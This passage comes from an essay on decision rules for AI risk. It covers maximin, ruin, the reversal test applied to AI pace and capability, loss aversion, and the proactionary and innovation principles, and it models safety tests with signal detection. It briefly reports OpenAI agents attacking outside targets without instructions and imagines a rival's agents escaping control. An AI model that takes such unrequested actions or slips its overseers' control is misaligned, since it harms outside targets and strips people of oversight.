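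Tokson argues that AI is a prime case for maximin, and also cites a survey in which, on Tokson's reading, most AI experts put the chance of extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more. These two arguments are hard to reconcile. If the 10% is roughly right, maximin is unnecessary, because a 10% chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 800 million expected deaths, and ordinary cost-benefit analysis would support very strong measures. If the 10% is close to worthless, it can't show that the threat is realistic. Tokson's best position is probably that the estimates are rough but informative, which would justify caution but not maximin, which is based only on the worst case.

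A person can also give extra weight to bad outcomes without claiming that their probabilities are unknown. Buchak (2023) argues in *Philosophical Foundations for Worst-Case Arguments* that this kind of risk avoidance supports the precautionary principle better than pessimism about unknown probabilities does.

Stewart suggests a two-step way to combine trade-offs with caution. Decision-makers first discard any option that isn't best on at least one probability estimate that is still credible. They then judge each remaining option by its average result on the estimate that is worst for it, and choose the option that does best. Suppose credible estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from 0.1% to 10%. If continuing is best at 0.1% and a halt is best at 10%, both survive the first step. The halt would probably be chosen in the second, because continuing when the chance is 10% would be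 much worse than halting when it is 0.1%. A halt so expensive that it wasn't best even at 10% would be discarded in the first step. The choice depends heavily on which estimates count as credible, and excluding the 10% estimate could reverse it.

### Ruin and tiny probabilities

In 2014 Nassim Taleb and colleagues argued that ruin, a harm from which there is no recovery, needs different treatment from other harms because a society that keeps taking small risks of ruin will eventually be ruined. With a 1% risk every decade, the chance of surviving a thousand years is about 37%. Human extinction would be ruin in this sense. The argument is weaker, though, for a danger that humanity faces only once. It also counts against halting AI development if the halt leaves people exposed for longer to another kind of ruin, such as an engineered pandemic.

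Giving ruin special weight raises the problem of tiny probabilities. Sunstein thinks that a 1 in 100,000 chance of 100,000 deaths deserves extremely serious attention, but that a one-in-a-billion chance of harm does not justify a huge investment unless the harm would be truly catastrophic. Extinction falls under that exception. A one-in-a-trillion chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 0.008 expected deaths, which is negligible. But if ten quadrillion people could live in the future and their lives count too, the same chance amounts to 10,000 expected deaths. Counting future lives this way could justify an enormous effort to prevent a scenario that someone simply made up.

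It is just as easy to invent far-fetched scenarios in which precaution leads to disaster. Perhaps only an AI system that people decline to build could have stopped some future asteroid. Without evidence for either story, neither is a good reason to act. Philosophers therefore usually require a minimum level of plausibility. Henry Shue calls this the "anti-paranoia requirement", as Jeroen Hopster notes. Requiring some evidence of how the harm would happen seems better than setting a numerical cut-off, since many small risks can add up to a large one.

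The objection from tiny probabilities does not apply to most of the experts in Tokson's survey, because a 10% chance is not tiny. A critic who thinks the chance is one in a trillion disagrees with them about the evidence and should argue about that.

### Rewriting "AI might kill us, so stop"

Stated as a general rule, the slogan is that we should stop any activity that might kill everyone. We can check whether this rule is consistent by applying it to a halt. A halt might kill everyone if careful developers obeyed it while a reckless one built the dangerous system, or if humanity later lacked the AI it needed to defeat an engineered pandemic. These outcomes may be unlikely, but the rule covers anything that "might" kill everyone, so it forbids the halt too. The rule therefore fails the check and cannot justify a halt, though this does not show that AI is safe or that a halt would be a mistake.

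The weakest part of the claim is the word "might". Tokson suggests estimating the risk in pieces: the chance that someone builds AI with abilities beyond those of humans, the chance that its goals conflict with human interests, and the chance that this leads to extinction. Each piece has some precedent, such as AI systems that already outperform people at particular tasks, or invasive species that wipe out native ones. Splitting the risk this way lets people find out which piece they disagree about and look for evidence on it. The combined estimate is still imprecise, since chances of 50%, 50% and 40% multiply to 10%, while 20% for each gives 0.8%.

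A more careful version of the claim might be:

- Harm condition: the activity could kill most of humanity.
- Knowledge condition: investigators have seen the cause of the harm at work on a small scale, and have specific evidence that it could soon work on a catastrophic one.
- Remedy: for one year, developers train no AI system more capable than today's, while existing systems stay in use.

The OpenAI agents that attacked outside targets without instructions are a small-scale example of the cause. People disagree much more about whether their successors could soon do the same on a catastrophic scale. The claim can now turn out to be wrong, since testing might show that developers can reliably contain stronger systems.

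The consistency check then has to cover each serious risk of a one-year halt. Some patients would probably die waiting for treatments that better AI would have helped to find. There could be very many such deaths, but they would not amount to most of humanity, so the rule does not forbid the halt because of them. They still count when weighing the halt's harms against its benefits. A pandemic could meet the harm condition, but because existing AI systems would stay in use, the rule would forbid the halt only if there were specific evidence that a year's delay would leave people defenceless.

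A rival developer is a more serious problem. Suppose there were good evidence that a company outside the halt was only months behind, that its agents had already escaped its control in small ways, and that a halt would put it in the lead. The danger from the halt would then meet the same two conditions as the danger from continuing, and the claim would fail the check. Supporters could repair the claim by making the halt depend on the rival joining, or by choosing another remedy, such as allowing training only in isolated facilities with outside inspectors. If isolation protected people as well as a halt would, it would be the more efficient remedy even without a rival, because it would sacrifice less of the benefit.

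Supporters could also rig the test by changing the harm condition to "AI could kill most of humanity". Deaths from a pandemic would then no longer count, however strong the evidence. This repeats the mistake of ignoring resistant bacteria when prescribing antibiotics. The harm condition should describe how large and how reversible the harm is, not its cause.

The argument "slowing AI might lead to millions of deaths, so build it as fast as possible" fails the same check, because building it as fast as possible might also lead to millions of deaths. To fix the argument, its supporters would have to name the medical treatments they expect, give evidence that those treatments need more capable models than today's, and estimate how many months a slowdown would delay them.

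## Reversing the proposal to expose a preference for the status quo

A claim can be precise and still appeal to people mainly because accepting it would keep things as they are. Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test to detect this bias. They were writing about critics who thought that raising human intelligence would have bad consequences overall, even if the method were safe and cheap. Some worried that cleverer people would get bored more easily or invent worse weapons. One asked what would happen to the status of Eton and Oxford if everybody could go there.

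Bostrom and Ord respond by asking whether it would be good to make people slightly less intelligent. Hardly anyone thinks so. But someone who opposes both raising and lowering intelligence has to believe that it is already at the best level for society, or at least that any small change would make things worse. That might be true, but it would be quite a coincidence, so Bostrom and Ord ask them to explain it. If they can't, it is reasonable to suspect status quo bias.

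### Why the present value is rarely the best

Suppose a graph plots how good the consequences are at each level of intelligence. The curve may have several peaks, or local optima. At a peak, a small change in either direction makes things worse, while on a slope, a small change makes things better in one direction and worse in the other. A typical curve is nearly all slope, so if nothing has moved the present level of intelligence towards a peak, it is probably not at one.

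Preferring the status quo to a change in either direction can be justified. A family that keeps its house at 20°C may dislike both 19 and 21, and nobody would call that bias, because they have tried other settings and come back to this one. Someone who fails to justify a preference for the status quo has usually not identified any process, like the family's trials, that could have led to a good setting.

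The argument is also weaker for large changes, as Bostrom and Ord concede in a footnote. Suppose a cake bakes best at 180°C and the oven is at 170. Ten more degrees would help, but a hundred more or a hundred fewer would ruin the cake. A cook would be right to reject both large changes, even without believing that 170 is ideal.

Some opponents of enhancement may pass the test at once. The philosopher Michael Sandel objects to genetic enhancement because it gives parents too much control over what their children are like. He also seems to think parents already have too much influence, so he wants less of it, not the present amount. The US President's Council on Bioethics did worse. It worried that much longer lives might be worth less, and asked whether this meant lives had already become too long. It then said it would not want to shorten them, denied that the present lifespan was ideal,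 and did not pursue the question further.

### Four reasons to leave things alone

Bostrom and Ord consider four ways to justify rejecting both an increase and a decrease. One is that evolution has already found the best value. This argument works well for the size of the human heart relative to the body, since natural selection would have removed a ratio that was much too large or too small. It works badly for intelligence. People no longer live in the environment they evolved in, and a sweet tooth, for example, once prevented starvation but now leads to diabetes. The drawbacks of a bigger brain have also shrunk, because food is plentiful enough to meet its energy needs and caesarean sections make a large head less dangerous at birth. Evolution may also have failed to produce improvements that needed several mutations at once, and it selects for having descendants rather than for living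 well.

Another justification for keeping the status quo is the cost of changing it. Few people doubt that the metric system is better than American units, but converting the United States might cost more than it is worth. Bostrom and Ord accept this argument against increasing height. If everyone became four inches taller, people would have to alter clothes, buildings and vehicles for no obvious benefit. They think the argument fails for intelligence, because schools would pay to rewrite their lessons only once, while the benefits would last.

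A critic can also argue that a change risks doing much more harm than good, even if the present value is probably not the best. Bostrom and Ord reply that uncertainty alone does not favour keeping the present value, since the results could also be much better than anyone expects. They imagine a tribe of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, debating whether to become as intelligent as we are. The tribe could not have foreseen music or medicine. The example illustrates well how hard benefits are to imagine, but it is poor evidence of how likely they are, because a species that had destroyed itself by becoming more intelligent would not be here to provide a counterexample. It is also less reassuring from the tribe's point of view, because *Australopithecus* is extinct.

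The last justification comes from person-affecting ethics, on which an action is good only if it benefits people who already exist or who will exist whatever we decide. On this view, there may be no reason to create cleverer people instead of ordinary ones. Bostrom and Ord reply that people alive today would benefit from a cleverer younger generation that could cure their diseases. They also point out that nobody would eat lead paint to become a little less intelligent, which suggests that becoming a little more intelligent would be good for a person. A very large enhancement might turn someone into a different person, but children also change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them.

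### The poisoned water supply

Disputes about transition costs and risk depend partly on intuition, which status quo bias could also distort. Bostrom and Ord therefore devised a second version, the double reversal test.

A chemical gets into the water supply, and nobody can remove it. It will cause mild brain damage in the whole population. Scientists have just developed a safe gene therapy that permanently raises intelligence by the same amount, so people take it and stay as intelligent as before. Many years later, the chemical is about to disappear. If people do nothing, they will recover from the damage, keep the effect of the therapy and end up more intelligent than ever before. Should they add more of the chemical to the water to keep their intelligence at its current level?

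Almost everyone would say no. But leaving the water alone has the same result as enhancing people who were never poisoned. Someone who would take the therapy and would not put the poison back therefore has a strong reason to support enhancement in the ordinary case.

The story separates preserving the present state from staying on the present course. People do the first by taking the therapy and the second by leaving the water alone. Bostrom and Ord argue that the second decision already accounts for transition costs and risks, because anyone who thought these were serious enough would put the poison back. Height is again a different case. If some natural factor threatened to make people shorter, growth hormone might be worth taking, but it would make sense to stop once the threat had passed.

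The philosopher Christian Weidemann finds the double test useful at times, but he warned in 2009 that it can confuse the issue, because the practical question about an enhancement is often whether its benefits outweigh its transition costs. His warning seems partly right. The scenario includes the costs of adapting schools and laws to cleverer people, since society still has to do this when the poison disappears. But it leaves out the cost and danger of introducing the therapy, because everyone has already had it, so the double test is weakest when those are the main objection.

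### What the critics dispute

Clarke (2016), in *The reversal test, status quo bias, and opposition to human cognitive enhancement*, thinks that Bostrom and Ord should modify their description of the test and be clearer about the burden of proof it imposes. Clarke also argues that they overlook a way to meet this burden, and that the test is useful in fewer situations than they suppose. Bostrom and Ord's own wording limits the test to continuous parameters. It therefore doesn't apply to a decision to release or withhold a particular AI model, which has no opposite direction to consider. In a dispute about gates, the test should be applied to the strictness of the safety checks, which can be raised or lowered.

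The philosopher Alfred Nordmann objected in 2007 that Bostrom and Ord's test puts the burden of proof on the wrong people. Those who warned about global warming had to produce evidence that it was real, but the test requires people who doubt a speculative technology to justify themselves before anyone has shown that it will work. Nordmann also rejected the choice between believing that human nature is already optimal and endorsing enhancement, because he did not see a human being as a set of traits that can be adjusted one at a time.

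The complaint about dials is fair, and it applies to AI too, where a faster pace also changes who controls the technology and how much time governments have to respond. The complaint about the burden of proof is less convincing, because the test requires reasons only from someone who has already concluded that a change would be bad, not from someone who has no opinion. Nordmann cited Bostrom's warning that human-level AI might exist by 2050 as one example of unsupported speculation, but the example now looks like a poor one.

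A deeper objection is that favouring what exists can be rational. In 1985 Coca-Cola replaced its drink with a sweeter one that had done better in blind tastings, and customers were furious at losing the original. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, uses this case to introduce the idea that people can have good reasons to prefer something because it is the status quo. Nebel does not claim that people always have such reasons. If a genie offered to switch British traffic to the right with no accidents or expense, the fact that people now drive on the left would seem to be no reason to refuse.

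The good reasons come from a principle that the philosopher G. A. Cohen defended. *Rescuing conservatism* (Cohen, 2011) describes it as a bias towards keeping what is valuable, even when something of greater value could replace it. Nebel illustrates it with the biblical story of Job, who loses his children and later has ten more. Even if the second family were in some way better, Job would have reason to wish he had kept the first. An opponent of enhancement can therefore answer the reversal test by saying that a change in either direction would damage something valuable that already exists, such as our present way of life. Nebel calls this only a partial rescue, because the benefits of the change may outweigh the damage, and warns that people may use the principle to rationalise keeping an unjust arrangement.

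*Against Conservatism About Value*, a blog post, goes further and argues that the principle simply turns status quo bias into a theory. Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, makes the more moderate point that someone who cares only about producing the best outcome can explain many of Cohen's cases by counting a thing's history as part of its value. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu (2013), in *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement*, support this with an example. Most people would not destroy Michelangelo's *David* so that he could carve something more beautiful from the same stone. They would object much less if he wanted to destroy a statue he had finished that morning. Both statues exist, so people seem to want to protect *David* mainly because of its long history.

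Some people argue that a future of digital minds could be as valuable as a human one, or more so. Even if they are right, Cohen's principle gives a reason to resist replacing a human future with a digital one. The University of Oxford's public lecture summary *Conservatism, Temporal Bias, and Future Generations* (2015) describes a related view, that our attachment to what we already value gives us strong reason to care whether our successors survive.

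But the principle does not always favour caution. Pugh and colleagues argue that drugs to extend life would conserve something valuable, and so would any AI system that could save patients who are now dying. They also suggest that we may be unable to make some radical changes quickly while respecting what exists, although slow change can be just as destructive. That would be a reason to care about the pace of AI rather than to stop it.

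Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* suggests that inclinations such as status quo bias probably still have some adaptive value, and questions the attempt to remove them. This is plausible for a new food or an unfamiliar river, but harder to believe for AI, which our ancestors never encountered. Bostrom and Ord's point about the sweet tooth applies here too.

### Reversing the pace of AI

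The applications to AI that follow are new constructions, and neither Bostrom nor Ord is responsible for them.

Applied to the pace of progress, the test is to ask anyone who opposes slowing AI down whether speeding it up would be good, for example through large public subsidies for chips and electricity, and to ask anyone who opposes speeding it up whether slowing it down would be good. Amodei, who wants a slower pace, and Lifland, who wants a pause, both pass. Huang probably passes too, since his advice that companies should run as fast as they can suggests that he would welcome more speed. The test flags people who think that both slower and faster progress would be worse. For example, a legislator who votes against every restriction and every subsidy because progress is going at about the right speed has to explain what made that speed right.

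The most natural explanation is that the market sets the pace. This resembles the argument from evolution and has the same weakness, which is that it explains the current pace without showing why that pace should be best for everyone. Competition pushes companies towards the most profitable pace, just as natural selection pushes towards having descendants. The most profitable pace could be too fast for outsiders who would suffer from an accident, or too slow for people who would benefit from a discovery without paying the company that made it.

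Transition costs are a better objection to small changes. Slowing down could leave half-built data centres idle, and speeding up could strain the electricity grid, so a 1% change in either direction might not be worth the trouble. A defender of the present pace can also consistently reject both a halt and a crash programme, because each is such a large change. Asking about changes of 10% or 20% in each direction is a better test of whether someone thinks the present pace is best.

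The pace has also increased, as Amodei noticed in the summer of 2026. Someone who thought the spring's pace was right and now thinks the autumn's is right should be able to point to something else that changed. Nebel suggests that a preference probably shows status quo bias if the person would give it up on learning that the preferred option was not the status quo. People can seldom test themselves this way, but a sudden acceleration comes close because it changes which pace is the status quo.

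Passing the reversal test proves little, though, because someone who would want AI to go slower, or faster, whatever its speed will always pass. Hofmann (2020), in *Progress bias versus status quo bias*, argues that status quo bias is at best one of many influences on attitudes to new technology. Hofmann uses "progress bias" for the influences that make people too optimistic, and proposes a separate test for it. The reversal test cannot detect progress bias, because enthusiasts do not favor the status quo. A simple supplement is to check that supporters of a slowdown can describe a pace that would be too slow, and that supporters of acceleration can describe one that would be too fast.

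### Reversing the level of capability

People who want to halt AI progress can easily answer the question about pace, but the question about capability is harder for them. If they think more capable AI would make the world worse, would slightly less capable AI make it better? Companies could, for instance, withdraw their newest models and go back to last year's. Someone who would welcome that passes the reversal test, while someone who would oppose it seems to believe that the current level of capability happens to be the best one.

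Businesses and hospitals have built their work around current models, so taking those away would be disruptive. That is a reason not to reduce AI capabilities, but it doesn't explain opposition to increasing them.

Irreversibility explains the objection to building stronger systems. Companies could switch the newest models back on if withdrawing them turned out to be a mistake, but there might be no way to recover if a much stronger system escaped human control. This is a form of the argument from risk, so it has to show that the possible losses outweigh the possible gains. Forgoing those gains can be irreversible too, as when patients die for lack of a treatment. The argument also raises the awkward question of why, if danger increases with capability, we shouldn't reduce capability below its current level.

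The best reply is that millions of people have used today's models, so we know roughly what harm they do, while nobody has tested the next ones. This explains why the preferred level coincides with the present one, since the same reasoning would favor the newest widely used models at any date. But if the objection to stronger models is that they are untested, testing should eventually answer it, so the argument supports requiring tests first or moving more slowly, not a permanent freeze. (How much such testing would be worth is the subject of "Checking whether waiting buys knowledge or safety".) Someone who thinks today's agents have already proved dangerous can't use this reply, and should probably want a lower level.

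Suppose someone wanted to freeze AI capabilities at the 2023 level in 2023 and wants to freeze them at the 2026 level now. This could reflect status quo bias, or the person could have learned from three years of experience that the models released since 2023 were tolerable. One way to tell is to ask what evidence would have persuaded them in 2023 to allow the 2024 models. If they were following the evidence, they should be able to answer.

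Many supporters of a slowdown object only to how soon a particular level is reached, so this version of the test does not apply to them.

### A chip shortage

A double reversal for AI needs an event that slows progress without anyone deciding to slow it. Suppose that capability rises by 10 points a year on some agreed scale, until a worldwide chip shortage halves the pace to 5 for several years. Governments could fund a programme that makes training twice as efficient, restoring the pace to 10. When the shortage ends, the pace will rise to 20 if the programme is still running, or return to 10 if nobody started it.

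People therefore make two decisions. At the start, they can launch the programme or accept the slower pace. At the end, those who launched it can keep it or shut it down, and those who did not can cap progress at 5 or let it recover.

| When the shortage starts | When the shortage ends | What the answers suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Launch the programme | Keep it, so the pace rises to 20 | A preference for faster progress than today's |
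| Launch the programme | Shut it down, so the pace stays at 10 | A preference for today's pace, which still needs a reason |
| Accept a pace of 5 | Cap progress at 5 | A preference for slower progress |
| Accept a pace of 5 | Let the pace return to 10 | A preference for whatever happens without intervention |

The top row corresponds to the people who take the gene therapy and leave the water alone. If they opposed the efficiency programme before the shortage, they should reconsider. A defender of the current pace who gives the answers in the bottom row is content with 5 when 5 is the default and with 10 when 10 is, so they don't seem to have a view about pace at all. They might have a principled objection to government intervention, but then they should argue for that instead of claiming that the present pace is best.

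Opponents of a slowdown often say that patients would die waiting for cures. If that is their main reason, they should treat the shortage as an emergency too, because it delays the same cures. An opponent who would accept the shortage but says an equal slowdown required by law would kill patients is probably more worried about the law than about the patients. Opponents also often say that a slowdown would let a rival country take the lead. They can consistently accept a shortage that affects everyone and reject a rule that binds only their own companies. People who answer this way might support a slowdown under an international agreement.

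Supporters of a slowdown should welcome the lower pace at the start and want to keep it at the end. Those who would accept the shortage but not the cap may doubt that anyone could enforce a cap fairly. That worry is sensible, and it shows why approving of the shortage does not commit a person to a slowdown by law. A shortage needs no inspectors and gives no official new powers. The story therefore leaves out the burdens of introducing the policy, which is Weidemann's problem again. The shortage also has a drawback that a limit on training would not, because people need chips to run existing models. A fairer version of the question would restrict the shortage to chips for training.

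People might also change their minds during the slow years. Someone who launched no programme and expected the pace to recover could decide, when the chips return, that a pace of 10 is alarmingly fast. This would be a reasonable response to evidence if safety researchers had found serious faults in existing models in the meantime, but status quo bias if everyone had merely got used to 5.

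## Weighing needless restriction against harm let through

Someone who passes the reversal test may still exaggerate the harm done by one kind of error. A regulator will block useful technologies if they think mostly about disasters, or let dangerous ones through if they think mostly about lost cures. The usual remedy is cost-benefit analysis, which means adding up the expected gains and losses from each option for everyone affected and choosing the option with the best total. Supporters of innovation think governments do this badly and have proposed several principles for doing it better. A simple formula helps tell which parts of these principles remove a bias and which introduce a new one.

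### The approval threshold

Suppose a regulator has to approve or block a technology, as drug regulators do with each new medicine. If the technology is harmless, approving it brings a benefit B. If it is harmful, approving it does a net harm H. Blocking it brings neither. If p is the probability that it is harmful, approval has an expected value of (1 − p)B − pH, which is positive when

p < B / (B + H).

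If the benefit B is 1 and the harm H is 9, the threshold is 1/10, or 10%. The regulator should approve the technology if the chance of harm is 7% and block it if the chance is 15%. The threshold depends only on the ratio of H to B, so the regulator has to judge how many times as large the harm is as the benefit, but not the absolute size of either. If the harm is 99 times as large, the threshold is 1%.

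A fixed standard of proof doesn't adjust for this ratio. With B at 1 and H at 9, a rule that blocks only technologies shown to be more likely than not harmful would approve one with a 40% chance of harm, for an expected loss of 3. A rule that requires 99.9% certainty of safety would block one with a 1% chance of harm, giving up an expected gain of 0.9.

Most restrictions prevent only some of the harm and lose only some of the benefit. If a measure loses an amount of benefit c when the technology is harmless and prevents an amount of harm a when it is harmful, it is worthwhile when p, the chance of harm, is above c/(a + c). Suppose a safety test would lose 0.1 units of benefit by delaying a harmless AI model and would prevent 6 of the 9 units of harm from a dangerous one. The test is worthwhile if the chance of harm is above about 1.6%, whereas a ban is worthwhile only above 10%. At 5%, the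 test is a good idea, but a ban is worse than doing nothing. If a rival would release a similar model anyway, any restriction prevents less harm, so the chance of harm must be higher to justify it, unless the rival also supplies the lost benefit.

### When loss aversion changes the verdict

Suppose the regulator compares everything with a world that lacks the technology and counts losses double, which is about the average in experiments on loss aversion. The harm of 9 then counts as 18, and the threshold falls from 1/10 to 1/19, or about 5.3%. Loss aversion therefore changes the decision only if the chance of harm is between 5.3% and 10%, where the regulator blocks a technology it would otherwise approve.

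A simple test for loss aversion is to recompute the verdict with losses and gains weighted equally. Loss aversion did not produce the verdict if it stays the same. If it changes, the person needs some other reason for the extra weight. Sometimes there is a good reason, such as when losing $10,000 would hurt a poor family more than gaining $10,000 would help it. But that is a real difference in welfare, so H should include it from the start. The test should remove only the weight that someone adds to a loss because it is a loss.

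Counting losses twice as heavily as gains halves the odds of harm at which the verdict changes, here from 1:9 to 1:18, whatever the stakes. Disagreements about AI are often much wider than that. If one person puts the chance of a catastrophe at 10% and another at 0.01%, their odds differ by a factor of about 1,100, so loss aversion probably doesn't explain their disagreement. Fear could still have distorted the first estimate, or wishful thinking could have distorted the second. The test can't be used to detect either distortion, because it takes everyone's estimates of p, B and H as given.

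The same test works on someone who wants to go faster. A person who regards future cures as already on their way will see blocking them as a loss. Doubling B instead of H raises the threshold to 2/11, or about 18%. This person would approve a technology with a 15% chance of harm, but would reject it if they weighted gains and losses equally.

### Max More's proactionary principle

The futurist Max More proposed an alternative to the precautionary principle after a 2004 conference of the Extropy Institute, a group that hoped to free people from their biological limits. His alternative, *The Proactionary Principle* (2005), has ten clauses.

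| Clause | Requirement | Compared with ordinary cost-benefit analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom to innovate | Those who propose a restriction bear the burden of proof | Favours approval |
| Objectivity | Use explicit forecasts, disinterested experts, a devil's advocate and review panels | Adds protection against bias |
| Comprehensiveness | Consider every reasonable option, including no action, and count lost opportunities | The same |
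| Openness | Consider the interests of everyone affected and let them contribute | Adds a right to be heard |
| Simplicity | Use methods no more complex than necessary | Little difference |
| Triage | Deal with proven threats before hypothetical ones | Favours approval |
| Symmetrical treatment | Judge technological and natural risks on the same basis | The same |
| Proportionality | Restrict only if the harm is both probable and severe, and discount harm that people can adapt to | Mostly favours approval |
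| Prioritisation | Put people before other species, immediate threats before distant ones, more certain threats before less certain ones, and irreversible harm before temporary harm | Mixed |
| Renewal | Set a trigger for revisiting the decision | Adds a way to correct mistakes |

The clauses on comprehensiveness and symmetry are sound, but they only describe proper cost-benefit analysis. The clauses on objectivity and renewal are more useful, because an analyst can fill in every column of a cost-benefit table and still be biased, and a restriction can last long after the reason for it is gone. More's first draft of *The Proactionary Principle* had only seven clauses and no trigger for review.

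The triage clause can lead to bad decisions. Suppose a government can prevent either 1,000 certain deaths from a known disease or a 1% chance that a new technology kills a million people. The technology's expected death toll is 10,000, but the disease would come first under triage. The proportionality clause has a similar fault. It requires both the probability and the severity to be significant, while under the approval threshold one can make up for the other. A 1% chance of harm 500 times larger than the benefit is a good reason to block a technology, even if 1% seems insignificant.

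It is reasonable to discount harm that people can adapt to, but people can also adapt to going without a technology, and the clause doesn't discount the harm of doing so. The prioritisation clause has conflicting implications for superintelligent AI, which is a less certain threat than cancer but also a less reversible one.

More also argues that the precautionary principle conflicts with common law, under which people who injure others are liable in proportion to how foreseeable the injury was. A precautionary ban works like a court injunction, except that no court has to approve it and nobody is responsible for the harm it does. This complaint is fair, because a company whose drug injures patients can expect lawsuits, while an agency that delays a good drug rarely has to pay damages for the deaths that result. But liability can't replace prevention when the damage is more than the company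 could pay.

According to More, widespread precaution would have left humanity without chlorinated water, electricity or X-rays. That may be true of a rule that demands proof of safety, but the weak version in the Rio Declaration calls only for cost-effective measures, and giving up chlorinated water would not have been cost-effective. Holbrook and Briggle point out in *Knowledge kills action* that More can present the two principles as opposites only by describing precaution in its most extreme form.

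### Stronger presumptions in favour of innovation

Steve Fuller, a sociologist, and Veronika Lipińska went further in their book *The Proactionary Imperative*. In the Breakthrough Institute interview *The Rise of the Up-Wingers Part Two*, Fuller proposes making the proactionary principle the general rule, so that anyone who wants precaution in a particular case must justify it. He thinks that people should treat risk as an opportunity and that laboratory experiments and simulations can't replace what people learn by using a technology in the real world. He wants society to compensate people who suffer losses instead of trying to prevent every loss. Holbrook and Briggle describe the welfare state Fuller has in mind, which would reward citizens for taking risks and protect them from the consequences.

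This goes beyond an ordinary tally of harms and benefits by including the value of learning from use and a duty to the people who get hurt. However, Holbrook and Briggle quote Fuller as contrasting policymakers who try to prevent the worst outcomes with those who pursue the best opportunities. Decision theorists call the second strategy maximax, which means choosing the option with the best possible outcome. Maximax ignores probabilities, just as maximin does. With B at 1 and H at 9, a policymaker following it would approve a technology that was 99% likely to be harmful.

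Fuller also suggests that biases can cancel out. He thinks promoters of huge engineering projects overestimate the benefits, which makes up for their underestimating the costs, so the projects get built. But both mistakes make a project look better than it is, so they add up. If B is really 1 and H is really 9, a promoter who doubles B and halves H will put the threshold at 31% instead of 10%.

Thierer (2016), in *Permissionless Innovation*, defends a more moderate default, under which people are generally free to try new technologies and anyone who wants to restrict them in advance must justify the restriction with a strict benefit-cost analysis. Thierer accepts government restrictions on uranium and bazookas, and thinks precaution might make sense when harm is highly probable, physical, immediate, irreversible and catastrophic, but says officials should also consider gentler measures, such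 as educating the public.

Thierer defends this default mainly on the grounds that people learn by trial and error and that the benefits of new technology almost always outweigh the drawbacks. The second claim could be true without justifying the default. Suppose 99 out of 100 inventions each do 1 unit of good and the last does 200 units of harm. Allowing all of them produces a net loss of 101. The default therefore works only if its exceptions catch the rare invention that does great harm, and Thierer's exceptions are narrow. If AI had a 10% chance of causing human extinction in 20 years' time, that harm would be neither highly probable nor immediate, so it would meet only three of the five conditions. Requiring an analysis from the regulator but not from the developer also makes it easier to overlook harms than benefits.

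The European innovation principle began as a more modest proposal. According to the World Economic Forum's *Does Europe dare to innovate?* (2014), the heads of 12 companies, including the chemical company BASF, wanted the EU to take full account of the effect on innovation whenever it considered precautionary laws. They agreed that precaution should come first where there was real danger and unacceptable risk. BusinessEurope's *Better Framework for Innovation* (2015), a joint statement with two other industry groups, extended the idea to all EU policy and called for effects on innovation to be "fully assessed and addressed". The European Commission's *Assessment of the State of Play of the Innovation Principle* (2026) covers the principle's role in preparing EU laws.

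BusinessEurope rightly points out two harms of regulation that regulators overlook. Rejecting a product may leave people with the risks of an older one, and heavy compliance costs push companies into "defensive" research that keeps existing products legal instead of creating better ones. Regulators should count both harms. But if they have already counted the treatments or jobs that a rule would prevent, they shouldn't add a penalty for its effect on innovation, because that would count the same loss twice.

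Corporate Europe Observatory's *Innovation principle trap* (2018) traces the innovation principle to the European Risk Forum, which it calls a lobby platform for chemical, tobacco and fossil fuel companies. It accuses these industries of using the principle to weaken EU laws. Even if that is true, lost innovation is still a downside of restriction.

### Replies from defenders of precaution

Stirling (2016), in *Precaution in the Governance of Technology*, argues that these critics misdescribe precaution. It rarely has to mean a ban, since officials can instead require labels, monitoring, licences or insurance. Properly applied, it covers every option, including business as usual. It also redirects innovation more than it stops it. For example, discouraging nuclear power helps renewable energy, and discouraging genetically modified crops helps other methods of plant breeding.

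The point about redirection is persuasive when a good substitute exists. A limit on general-purpose AI might likewise encourage narrower systems, such as models that only design proteins, but these might not do everything a more capable general model could. Whatever they could not do would be a loss caused by the limit. Covering every option also means examining the dangers of delay, which Steel's consistency requirement already includes.

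Stirling's most serious objection, which applies to ordinary risk assessment as well as to the rival principles, is that regulators often can't calculate an expected harm. The calculation requires a list of possible outcomes and a probability for each, and regulators often lack one or both. For example, the mechanisms by which chemicals damaged the ozone layer and cattle developed BSE (mad cow disease) came as a surprise, so the problem was more than a miscalculated probability. Stirling adds that established industries are usually in the best position to get their own assumptions accepted as neutral science, as happened with asbestos and leaded petrol.

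Stirling acknowledges that surprises can also be pleasant, so ignorance is a weaker reason to block a technology than to look for blind spots, ask people outside the industry, and choose policies that would still work reasonably well if the forecasts were wrong.

Holbrook and Briggle doubt that either principle can settle much. In a dispute about fracking, an environmentalist might see pollution as the worst outcome and an investor might see a poor return as the worst, so both could claim to be cautious. Holbrook and Briggle think people should discuss more practical questions in each case, such as who pays for safety studies and who is responsible if something goes wrong.

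### Making the two principles compatible

Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that weak versions of the two principles are compatible. Scientific uncertainty is not a reason to postpone worthwhile protection under the weak precautionary principle, as in the Rio Declaration, or to postpone worthwhile approval under a weak innovation principle. Both require a full account of the losses from needless restriction and from allowing harm. Strong versions conflict because their supporters treat health or the freedom to innovate as a value that no amount of anything else can outweigh.

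Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, a method for deciding how to act on imperfect evidence. Regulators run a test and ask how many times more likely its result would be if the technology were harmful than if it were harmless. They should restrict the technology when this number, the likelihood ratio, is above

(probability of harmless / probability of harmful) × (B / H),

where both probabilities are the estimates from before the test. This is the approval threshold in another form. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the earlier odds of harm gives the new odds, and the regulator restricts the technology when these are above B/H.

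This form has the advantage of including the quality of the evidence. Suppose that 10% of AI models are harmful, that harmless models score 0 on average in a safety test, and that harmful ones score 2, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. If the harm is 9 times the benefit, the best policy is to block every model that scores above 1. This blocks 16% of harmless models and lets through 16% of harmful ones. If the harm is 900 times the benefit, the best cut-off falls to −1.3, which lets through about 0.05% of harmful models but blocks about 90% of harmless ones.

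Suppose researchers invent a better test, in which harmful models score 4 on average. If the harm is still 900 times the benefit, the regulator should block only about 20% of harmless models and would still let through less than 0.1% of harmful ones. So someone who wants fewer needless restrictions has a strong reason to fund better safety tests, even if they don't share other people's fears.

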